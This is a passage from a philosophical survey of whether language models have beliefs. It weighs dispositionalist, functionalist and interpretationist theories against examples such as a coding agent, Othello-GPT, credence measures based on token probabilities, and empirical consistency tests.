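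If there is no inventory of beliefs, there is no total, and no fact about what share of a person's beliefs are true or how many she gained last year. If we tested Cynthia on twenty dispositions and found that she had seventeen, the result would measure how well she fits one description, not how many beliefs she has, and it would depend on which twenty we chose and how we weighted them. Curry's complaint that dispositionalism alone can't tell one belief from another is fair, but it is an objection only if beliefs should come in definite numbers.

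Owens (2014), in a doctoral thesis on Schwitzgebel's theory, develops a version in which talk about beliefs describes the person's whole profile, without a separate stereotype for each belief. This version fits the counting puzzle even better because it drops the idea of one pattern per belief. But someone who thinks that Cynthia has a single stored map of her kitchen can also say that many descriptions fit one thing. The puzzle is therefore evidence against the view that beliefs are a list of stored sentences, but not against every kind of stored representation.

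### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel calls his view a form of superficialism. On a superficial account of a property, having it is just a matter of showing a certain pattern in readily observed features, while on a deep account it depends on whatever explains that pattern. For example, a superficial account of what makes an animal a cat might appeal to its fur, its legs and its habit of chasing smaller animals, and a deep account to its DNA and ancestry. For belief, he treats behaviour, conscious experience and ordinary transitions between thoughts as the surface. Brain states and the details of a mind's architecture are below the surface, so they affect what a person believes only by giving her the dispositions she has.

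He first defends this by appealing to intuitions about cases, such as that of an alien whose mind works as differently from ours as possible. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror and utters a word it regularly uses for things it finds ugly. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, thinks less of people who buy them, and feels what a person would feel in its place. Most of us would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous, without asking how it stores information.

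Schwitzgebel also gives an example of someone who has the representation but lacks the dispositions. A future brain scanner finds a sentence in Andi's belief box that means "giraffes are born six feet tall". But if you ask her, she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise. It seems wrong to say that she believes what the scanner found. Representationalists can reply that a sentence Andi never uses as a belief isn't in her belief box. The alien is a better example against them, since it has everything we would normally look for in a believer.

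His second defence is pragmatic. We care what people believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has the same dispositions but a different internal architecture, so we say that he "schmelieves" it. We would soon want a word for the dispositions they share, because those are our reason not to give either of them plaid dungarees for a birthday. We would also need the word for new acquaintances whose architecture we know nothing about. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" already means having such dispositions, or should mean that.

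The third defence is a reply to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's objection that a scientific account of belief has to describe the underlying mechanism. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying the mechanism, but he thinks the result would be a science of human or mammalian minds. Building human architecture into the definition of belief would rule out AI belief before we looked at anything else about the system. A dispositional definition can also be scientific, as in personality psychology, which defines extraversion by what extraverts are like.

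In an earlier post, also called *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2016), Schwitzgebel said he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists found a single structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school. This concession is hard to reconcile with the argument about Trina and Jordan. If the word for what they share is more useful now, it would still be more useful after the discovery, so the pragmatic defence is stronger without the concession.

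It also depends on accepting that our purposes can help determine what belief is. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief is deep, because people assume that stored inner states cause what others do. Schwitzgebel suspects that it contains both superficial and deep strands. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he argues that when a concept leaves a case open, we can choose how to classify it, often based on our interests and values. On that approach, a psychologist studying memory and an employer deciding whether to trust Juliet with hiring could reasonably use different accounts of belief.

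### Circles, causes and actors

The best-known objection to dispositionalism is that it is circular. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm gave the example of Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go there only if he wants to pick her up and has roughly correct beliefs about how to get there. So a definition of his belief in terms of his behaviour has to include a desire and other beliefs, and definitions of those would have to include further beliefs and desires.

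Schwitzgebel doesn't mind this, because he only wants to say when a person has a particular belief, not to replace all talk about the mind with talk about something else. He can therefore take her other beliefs and desires for granted. This reply is fair for his purposes but less helpful with a machine, since we may not know whether it has any beliefs or desires to take for granted.

A more ambitious reply uses a technique that bears the name of Frank Ramsey, who also measured belief with bets. Take three states: believing that the beer is in the fridge, believing that it is in the shop, and wanting a beer. Everyday psychology links them to behaviour, and we can state the links with variables in place of the names:

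There are states *x*, *y* and *z* such that someone in *x* and *z* tends to walk to the fridge, and someone in *y* and *z* tends to walk to the shop.

This sentence doesn't contain the words "believe" or "want". It defines the three states together, by their places in the pattern, so none of the definitions has to come first. A real version would need far more states and links to pick out one belief. Functionalists usually answer the circularity objection with a sentence of this kind, and Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that even a behaviourist can use one if the variables stand for whatever underlies the dispositions. But a theory that does this refers to underlying states, so it is no longer about dispositions alone.

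Another objection is that a disposition can't explain the behaviour it is a disposition to produce. If believing there is beer in the fridge includes tending to go there for one, it seems empty to say that Cynthia went because she believed it. But we do say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and this is informative, since it might have broken because someone hit it with a hammer. Similarly, we learn from the explanation that Cynthia wasn't going for ketchup and that she will be surprised if the beer is gone, but not how her brain got her off the couch. Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't invent a mechanism just to fill that gap, any more than we should explain extraversion by supposing that extraverts have an internal switch set to "E".

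People's behaviour also doesn't always match their beliefs. An actor playing a man who loves plaid dungarees may praise them all evening but privately find them hideous. Conversely, Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain but show almost none of the usual signs, and Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", who have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them in any way. The actor isn't much of a problem for a dispositional account, because his dispositions include what he would say and do offstage. The weather watchers are harder to explain. Schwitzgebel can say that they still have the thoughts and feelings of believers, and that their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. A narrow dispositionalist can't appeal to their feelings, and if their thoughts count only because of the behaviour they would lead to, it is unclear what makes the weather watchers believers.

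### Whether beliefs have stereotypes

Moore and Botterill argue that beliefs don't have dispositional stereotypes, because the effect of a belief always depends on the believer's other mental states, including desires. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock wouldn't drink from it, but Socrates was certain that his did and drank it anyway.

They grant that a few beliefs appear to have stereotypes. People who believe that it is raining usually want to stay dry, so they take umbrellas. The belief that there is beer in the fridge also seems to have a stereotype, but it comes from widely shared tastes, and someone who disapproved of alcohol might throw the beer out. Many other beliefs affect behaviour in no standard way. A person who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep. Beliefs such as that Napoleon died on St Helena have so little to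 do with everyday desires that their stereotype would consist only of saying so when one wants to be informative.

Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's theory to defining the distance between two places by how long it takes to travel between them by various means of transport, with an exception for limping. Journey times depend on the distance, and they think behaviour similarly depends on the information a belief contains. On their view, the belief is that information.

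Schwitzgebel doesn't discuss Moore and Botterill's paper in his defence of superficialism, but one of his examples suggests an answer. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous will normally refuse to wear them, but she might put them on to repel a suitor. He counts her disposition to do so as part of the belief that they are hideous. The stereotype therefore includes what the person would do given many different desires, and we can extend it to new situations. Stalnaker's rule covers both the early riser and the late sleeper, because both act in ways that would satisfy their desires if it were 6.30. The belief about Napoleon also has more effects than Moore and Botterill allow. Someone who has it will conclude that he died on an island, and will be surprised by a biography in which he dies in Paris.

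Moore and Botterill still have a point, because we work out which dispositions belong to a belief by starting from its content and asking what someone with that information would do. A dispositionalist can reply that this is only how we list the dispositions, and that having the belief still consists in matching the list. But the dispositionalist must then explain what makes one pattern of dispositions a belief about Napoleon and another a belief about beer.

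### What a machine would need

According to narrow dispositionalism, a machine believes something if it has enough of the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some AI systems already meet this condition. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a "memory stream", a file that records its observations and plans in ordinary sentences. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

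Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for the agent's belief is its having a sentence with the right content in the memory stream. For a narrow dispositionalist, that sentence matters only because of the dispositions that come with it, although the proposal sounds like representationalism. On the dispositionalist view, an agent with the same dispositions but no such sentence would believe the same things.

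The coding agent would need a similar pattern to believe that the settings file is in "config". It should tend to open that folder when changing a setting, and to name it when a user asks where the file is. It should conclude that deleting the folder would delete the settings, and stop looking there after finding the folder empty. One correct command wouldn't be enough, because the pattern has to hold over a range of tasks. An occasional odd answer from sampling needn't count against the belief, since a disposition only concerns what the system will probably do. An instruction to keep file locations secret would excuse the agent's silence, as stinginess excuses Joe's. But if the agent often searched other folders first, and nothing in its task explained why, it would be at best an in-between case of belief.

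Narrow dispositionalists could still disagree about which behaviour matters. If belief requires dispositions to move a body, a robot might have beliefs but a model that only produces text could not. If dispositions to use language are enough, a text-only model might have beliefs too.

On the wide view, an agent with no experiences would be at best an in-between believer, however well it matched the rest of the stereotype. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief requires experiences. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. They also say they know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that the wide view explains more than a narrow view that includes cognitive dispositions.

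Schwitzgebel defends the wide view mainly on practical grounds. When we ask what a friend believes, we want to know what she thinks and feels as well as what she will do. He also imagines someone who behaves as if plaid dungarees were hideous but feels delight whenever she sees them. We would hesitate to say that she finds them hideous. That seems right, but it shows only that the wrong experiences can count against a belief, not that a lack of experiences would. Schwitzgebel expects people's intuitions to differ about a being with no experiences.

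The practical argument also gives different results for different machines. Someone who uses a companion robot may care a great deal about whether it feels anything, while a programmer mostly wants to know where the coding agent will look for the file. Schwitzgebel does not strongly object to defending a purely behavioural account on practical grounds, and he coined the term "belief*" for belief that does not require experience.

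## Belief as a functional role or a useful interpretation

Even if beliefs are evident in dispositions, we can still ask what produces those dispositions. Functionalists say a belief is an inner state with certain typical causes and effects, whatever that state is made of. Interpretationists care less about inner states. They say Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge if this belief belongs to the set of beliefs and desires that makes the best sense of what she does.

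### Lewis's method

In papers from 1970 and 1972, David Lewis explained how to define mental terms by comparing everyday psychology to a detective's account of a murder. The detective tells the assembled guests that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields, Y set a time bomb, and X gave Z a lead pipe. The guests understand "X", "Y" and "Z" before they know who these people are, because the story tells them what each one did. If they later learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, they can conclude that Plum is X.

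Lewis thought that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning in the same way. Here the story consists of commonplaces about how mental states arise from what people perceive, lead to one another and produce behaviour. We write it as one long sentence, T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), with variables in place of the mental terms, like the sentence about the fridge and the shop. If exactly one sequence of states makes T true, Lewis defines the first mental term as the name of the first state in the sequence, the second as the name of the second, and so on.

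The story doesn't have to be perfect. If the detective got the time of the bomb slightly wrong, Plum would still be X. But if nobody had done anything like what he described, "X" would name no one. Similarly, a functionalist who looks inside a language model might find states that fit the everyday story of belief closely, roughly, or not at all.

A separate variable for each of Cynthia's billion beliefs about beer would be unmanageable. In later work Lewis relied instead on a general principle like Stalnaker's, which links beliefs and desires to the behaviour they tend to cause. We can use this principle to work out the contents of all her beliefs and desires together, which brings Lewis's functionalism close to interpretationism.

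### Roles and what fills them

A functional role is a pattern of causes and effects, and the state that has those causes and effects fills the role. Some state of Cynthia's brain presumably fills the role of believing that there is beer in the fridge. The coding agent's old folder listing and the activations the network computes from it might together fill the role of believing that the settings file is in "config". Lewis identified a mental state with whatever fills the role, so for him Cynthia's belief is a state of her brain. Other functionalists identify the mental state with the more abstract property of having some state or other that fills the role. Both versions allow machines to have beliefs.

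Functionalism differs from dispositionalism because two systems could behave identically but have different internal causes. Imagine two coding agents that tell users the settings file is in "config" and open that folder when they need the file. One agent has a single record of the location, which it uses for both purposes. The other has one record for answering questions and another for opening files, and it always updates them together. Nobody could tell the agents apart by watching them work. But if an engineer edited only one of the second agent's records, it would tell users the file is in one folder and look for it in another.

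A dispositionalist can treat the agents alike. A functionalist may say that only the first has a belief, because a single state explains both what it says and what it does. How much this difference matters depends on how detailed the functionalist's psychological theory is. Records aren't part of everyday psychology, so a functionalist who relies on it could let the second agent's two records fill the role of a belief jointly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who take their theory from cognitive science, would have more reason to treat the agents differently.

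### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits (the physical stance) or from what we know of its program (the design stance). But most opponents use the intentional stance. They assume that the computer wants to win and believes what it should about the position, so they expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way is a believer in the full sense.

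Dennett argued that the intentional stance captures real patterns that someone could miss even if they knew all the physics. He imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth from the motions of particles. The Martian and an Earthling listen as a woman answers a call from her husband. She repeats his news that he is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by an enormous calculation, and without the concepts of belief and desire, it can't see how the Earthling did it.

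In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every detail. Listing every dot in a striped picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits. If nine dots are misprinted, we can instead state the rule for the stripes and list the nine errors. Each error takes 10 bits to locate, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions, so the errors take 90 bits and the whole description is much shorter than 900. But if coin tosses had determined the colour of every dot, there would normally be no shorter description. Belief attributions also describe behaviour imperfectly, but with few enough errors to be useful.

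Requiring attributions to be useful also rules out some silly ones. Dennett joked that we could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This fits everything the lectern does, but we don't need it to predict that the lectern will stay where it is.

Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, connects this approach with the idea that a good decision-maker believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and capabilities. He recommends Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's work, including a 2025 interpretationist guide, on how such ideas might apply to language models. For example, if we assume that the coding agent wants to change a setting and believes what the old listing shows, we can predict that it will open "config", even if we know nothing about its weights.

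### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker without already knowing the speaker's language or beliefs. This is difficult because we need to know one to work out the other. In his example, a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two kinds of boat look alike and differ mainly in the position of the second mast. Your companion may have misjudged where the mast is and so have a false belief about the boat, or may have a true belief but use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

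Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. An interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and look for the meanings and beliefs that best fit everything the speaker says. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses the word differently. Charity doesn't guarantee the right answer in any particular case, but we couldn't begin to interpret a speaker without it, because if he might be wrong about everything, any interpretation of his words would fit what he says.

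The same approach helps with the model that writes "The capital of France is Lyon" for a quiz. We could suppose that it believes this and wants to tell the truth, or that it believes the capital is Paris and wants to provide the false sentence the user asked for. The second interpretation is better because it also fits what the model says about Paris in the rest of the conversation. We reached this conclusion by comparing whole sets of beliefs and desires, not by finding a single belief to match the sentence about Lyon.

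Several sets of beliefs may fit equally well. Davidson thought that some of the differences between them are as harmless as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dennett went further and allowed that two sets could lead to different predictions, each with its own errors, without any deeper fact to determine which set is correct. Such a view would explain why nobody can count Cynthia's beliefs. An interpreter who credits her with one rich belief about the beer may predict her behavior as well as one who credits her with a hundred simpler beliefs.

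Curry argues in *Interpretivism and norms* (2020) that interpretationists must accept some indeterminacy because people attribute beliefs by many different standards. Interpretationists can deny that these standards help determine what someone believes, or they can let the relevant standard vary with context. Curry thinks that either way, what someone believes may be indeterminate between interpreters. Such indeterminacy would explain why Juliet's black student and her debating opponent can both describe her reasonably, but it may be too permissive for a safety test that has to give one answer.

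### Reading credences off choices

Frank Ramsey gave interpretationists a mathematical method in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed a full theory in 1954. They worked out a person's credences from her choices. Suppose she accepts a bet that wins 2 if a restaurant is open and loses 1 if it is closed. If *p* is her credence that it is open, and she values the stakes at face value, the bet is worth taking when

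2*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* > 1/3.

But if losing 1 hurts her as much as winning 2 would please her, the condition is

2*p* − 2 × (1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* > 1/2.

So when she accepts the bet, we can't tell whether she thinks the restaurant is probably open. She may have a credence of 0.4 and not mind losing, or a credence of 0.6 and hate losing. We can infer what she believes from her behaviour only if we also know what she wants.

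Ramsey solved this by comparing many choices. He first looked for a claim that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin will land. Suppose she prefers prize A to prize C but doesn't mind whether she gets A for heads and C for tails or the reverse. Then her credence in heads must be 1/2, and we can use gambles on the coin to measure how much she values other prizes. If she is indifferent between prize B and an even chance of A or C, B is halfway between them in value. Once we have such a scale, we can measure her other credences. Suppose A is worth 10 to her, C is worth 0, and another prize, D, is worth 7. If she is indifferent between D and a gamble that gives A if the restaurant is open and C if it isn't, her credence that it is open is 7/10.

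As Wilder explains, Savage's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences are coherent enough must act as if she were maximizing expected value according to some set of probabilities. We can call those probabilities her beliefs. The method works only for someone with such preferences, and it needs a further assumption about value. Suppose Nadia thinks there is an even chance of rain tomorrow and values a dollar the same in any weather. Her brother thinks the chance is only 1/3, but a dollar is worth twice as much to him if it rains, because he will need a taxi. For a bet that pays *a* dollars if it rains and *b* dollars if it doesn't, they calculate:

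Nadia: ½ × *a* + ½ × *b* = ½(*a* + *b*)

Her brother: ⅓ × 2*a* + ⅔ × *b* = ⅔(*a* + *b*)

They will rank all such bets in the same order, so no bet in dollars could reveal that they disagree about the weather. Savage ruled out cases like this by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on what happens.

That assumption is reasonable for small bets between people, but we know less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. A coding agent that opens "config" first may be acting as if the file were probably there, or as if "config" were merely the quickest folder to check. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk in which the speaker gives models medical decision tasks and infers their utilities from their reported beliefs and their decisions. When an audience member objects to the word "beliefs", the speaker replies that it isn't clear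 what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a fair reply, but the method still depends on the assumption that the reported probabilities are the ones that guide the decisions. Researchers can test this by checking whether a single credence predicts a model's choices.

### Credence from the word "yes"

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to get a credence from token probabilities without any bets. They ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and look at how probable a "yes" is. That probability alone would be too low, because the model might say "yeah" or "indeed". So they add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, which gives an assent score, as(*p*). The total is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore add up the ways to disagree as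 well, which gives ds(*p*), and leave out every other reply:

cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, other ways to agree 0.1, ways to disagree 0.15, and evasive replies 0.25. Ignoring the evasive replies, its credence is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Hofweber and colleagues also leave phrases like "I am quite sure that *p*" out of the calculation, so that they can ask whether the model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

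This solves part of the problem of different wordings. But a person who is 80 per cent sure that a restaurant is open will normally say "yes" every time someone asks her, not four times in five. If training rewards a model for giving the more likely answer, it too should say "yes" nearly every time it is more confident than not, and its score will be close to 1 even for claims it is only fairly sure of. The score measures how reliably a model agrees, which may differ from how strongly it believes. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict the proposal to "revealed" belief, and say that it won't work for a model that can lie.

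The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences are coherent. Hofweber and colleagues accept this because they think coherence is a requirement of rationality, not part of what a credence is. A model could have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and also 0.6 that it won't. They explain what is wrong with this using the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Whether or not it rains, the model's score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Lower scores are more accurate, so the incoherent credences are less accurate in either case. This gives a system a reason to be coherent only if it aims at the truth.

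### Representation and action in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models satisfy existing theories of belief. They consider representation first, because a model's internal states might represent the world even if its behaviour were too disorganized for it to count as a believer. They examine five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and were selected for this role by some process.

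Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify from the model's internal activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. This shows that the activations carry the information but not that the model uses it. So the researchers altered the activations as if a piece on the board had changed colour, and the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Functionalists look for this kind of evidence because it concerns what an internal state causes. But Goldstein and Levinstein also report later work suggesting that the model uses thousands of narrow rules,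 rather than a few general principles, to derive its moves from the board.

They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that belief also requires. They don't think it matters much that many models can only produce text. A person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs, and text allows quite complicated behaviour. For example, Mei and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither player gets anything if the other, the responder, refuses. One version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had already played the responder.

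Coding agents are stronger evidence, because they divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. The first is that an agent's goals come from the user. This doesn't seem serious to me, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. The second is that an agent often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, which matters less for agents that keep notes between sessions. The third is that training may have left the agent with competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. That would be a real problem for an interpretationist, who needs a coherent set of desires, together with the agent's behaviour, to work out its beliefs.

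They consider instability the most serious threat, since a slight change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. They suggest that each session might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or that one agent might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. But if we can explain any inconsistent answer as an attempt to please, no answer will count against the beliefs we have assigned. The second suggestion helps only if it predicts when the answers will change, for instance when the user has revealed an opinion.

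Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think this whole approach starts in the wrong place. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue directly from what models plainly do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, to the conclusion that they have beliefs and desires. One such argument is that answering a question correctly requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. Hofweber and colleagues warn against a quick argument of this kind. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow know nothing. Cappelen and Dever can reply that snow doesn't answer questions. But whether a chatbot answers questions in the sense that requires knowledge, or only produces text that answers them for us, is nearly the same question as whether it has beliefs.

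### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to postpone that dispute. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of something that believes *p*. Interpretationists would say that this is simply belief, but Chalmers only defines the term and does not say whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. A programmer can then say that the agent quasi-believes the file is in "config", and use this to predict what it will do, without first settling what belief is. Chalmers also uses the term to ask which entity in a conversation has the quasi-beliefs.

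Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term "quasi-belief" useful but points out that it is purely stipulative, so applying it to a model doesn't show whether the model has beliefs. People could easily forget this and read "quasi-belief" as "fake belief". The term also differs from Schwitzgebel's "belief*", which drops any requirement of conscious experience but doesn't define belief in terms of interpretation.

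A critic could still object that models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. Chalmers replies that a core of consistent behaviour is enough to support many quasi-beliefs, even if a model is too inconsistent on some subjects to have any. This is plausible for a belief about the capital of France, but less clearly so for a model's opinions about itself or for anything it says differently to different users.

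### Lookup tables and thermostats

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could discuss French geography as well as anyone, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, a system can behave as if it has beliefs without having any.

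Functionalists have a good reason to deny that the machine has beliefs. It stores each reply separately, so no single state explains both why it calls Paris the capital in one conversation and why it sends a traveller there in another. Nothing in it has the role of a belief. Interpretationists can point out that no such machine could exist. If each of 50 exchanges allowed just 100 sensible remarks, the programmers would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that really spoke so well would have to work in some other way. But this doesn't answer Block's objection, which is about what belief is, not what can be built. Interpretationists could add that lookup tables don't have beliefs. That seems sensible, but they would then be accepting that internal causes matter.

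Schwitzgebel distinguishes his view from theories that would attribute beliefs even to a piece of balsa wood if it behaved in the right way. He can exclude the wood because he also requires conscious experience. A functionalist who doesn't require experience can exclude it because of its internal structure.

Some critics think language models are much like Block's machine because they have memorized so much text. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two experiments that count against this. In the first, researchers trained a model on Othello games but left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The model played games with that opening as well as it played the others. In the second, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a model on modular addition, in which numbers start again after a certain point, as hours do on a clock. At first the model memorized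 its training examples and did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method that in effect placed the numbers on a circle, and it then did well on new examples. These experiments show that training to predict the next token can produce more than a lookup table, but the models were small and their tasks narrow, so the results don't show how much of a chatbot's knowledge is memorized.

The opposite worry is that the standards for belief are too low. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that a thermostat could believe that the room is too cold, too hot or just right. Unlike most believers, it would have so few possible beliefs that we could count them. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

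Dennett was willing to call a thermostat a minimal believer, but he thought its beliefs had hardly any definite content. The same device could keep a room warm or, with different connections, keep a tank full, and nothing in the device would show whether its beliefs were about the room or the tank. If we gave it more ways to detect the room and more ways to heat it, fewer interpretations would fit. We also gain very little by saying that an ordinary thermostat believes the room is cold, since "it turns on below 19 degrees" predicts the same behaviour, whereas no rule that short will predict what a coding agent does. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions on representation to a slight degree, and say that language models meet them to a greater degree. This is a reasonable answer for anyone who accepts that belief comes in degrees,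 but someone who is certain that thermostats believe nothing will probably want a different theory.

### Norms of belief

The philosopher Hernandez Flowerman raises a different objection, that belief is subject to norms and that language models, because of their structure, can't have such states. She argues that language models have no beliefs if belief has a norm, whether in a trivial or purely conceptual sense or in a stronger one. A functionalist who defines belief only by its causes and effects can reply that belief has no norms. That reply would be harder for Davidson, whose interpreter has to use standards of rationality to find out what anyone believes.

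Hofweber and colleagues explain why someone might accept such a norm. If you imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your imagining isn't defective just because it is false, but a false belief that you are the head chef is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. They then argue that a base model has no states governed by this norm. It is trained only to predict text, so an internal state is defective if it leads to bad predictions, and a false representation of the world that improved the predictions would not count as a defect. On this view, a detailed representation of the world wouldn't be enough to give a base model beliefs.

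But they think that further training can change this. If people reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states may acquire the function of being true. Training on text selected for accuracy, or connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera, might have the same effect. They admit that human raters can reward only what they take to be true. I don't think this is a serious objection by itself, because parents and teachers correct children on the same basis. It matters more that developers also reward other things, such as being helpful and polite, and nothing guarantees that training will favor truth when these conflict.

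Grace Helton argues that something that can't revise its states in response to evidence has no beliefs. Her reasoning is that a person who believes something ought to change her mind when she gets strong evidence against it, and nobody ought to do what they can't do. A model might seem to fail this test because its weights normally stay fixed after training, but Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to what is in the context window. For example, a model may answer a question about Marie Curie's nationality better after seeing the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, because the examples show what kind of answer to give. They concede that the model doesn't keep what it has learned for later conversations, but people also forget things they have learned.

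Hofweber and colleagues are more doubtful, because they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model. The answer seems fairly clear for a coding agent, at least. If it opens "config", finds the folder empty and starts to look elsewhere, it has responded to the new listing as evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein note that Helton's test might therefore allow a model to have occurrent beliefs, in its activations, but no standing ones, because the weights don't respond to evidence. On that account, the agent could believe that the file is in "config" while it works on the task, but no chatbot could believe between conversations that Paris is the capital of France.

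## Whether language models behave like believers

We can ask whether a language model behaves like a believer without first deciding whether it has experiences. In Schwitzgebel's terminology, a system has a "belief\*" if it has the behavioural dispositions of a believer, along with whatever cognitive dispositions we can explain in terms of behaviour.

### Five conditions for belief\*

Schwitzgebel gives five conditions for a language model to believe\* something. For the content that Paris is the capital of France, they are roughly these:

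- The model consistently says so when someone asks.
- It often says so, or says things that fit with it, when the matter is relevant to something else, such as a plan for visiting the French capital.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
- It usually draws obvious conclusions from it when they matter, for example that a museum in Paris is in the French capital.
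- These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence that Paris isn't the capital.

He leaves the conditions imprecise on purpose, because our descriptions of people's beliefs and personalities are imprecise too. On a sensible reading of them, the answer "Lyon" in the quiz would still be excused.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions, because they changed their answers, lost track of what they had said and made inconsistent inferences. For example, when asked which element is two places to the right of manganese on the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes correctly answered cobalt and sometimes didn't, so he thought it probably had no belief\* on the subject. ChatGPT 4.5 was just as inconsistent about whether waffles are better than eggs, though many people have no settled view on that either.

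He was more positive about common knowledge. Models gave very stable answers about the capital of France and used the fact well in inferences, which he thought was probably enough for belief\*. For doubts about this, he refers readers to *Do LLMs Have Beliefs?*, a 2026 paper by Ganapini, Sokol and Chawla. He thinks the practical difficulty is finding where a model's beliefs\* end and its unreliable answers begin. His verdict is about models now more than eighteen months old, and a few conversations can't show how widely a newer model meets the conditions.

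### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder propose a more systematic test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. Like interpretationists, they treat useful prediction as a reason to attribute beliefs, but only if the prediction depends on something that works as a belief would. As Wilder points out elsewhere, a system can be perfectly predictable without having any beliefs. Smolin and Wilder therefore check whether a single number, representing the model's credence in a claim, can predict the model's answers to many different prompts about that claim.

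They used three kinds of case, with 500 cases of each kind. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other. Each of the nine models answered 16 prompts per case, giving 216,000 answers.

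The models were Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra.

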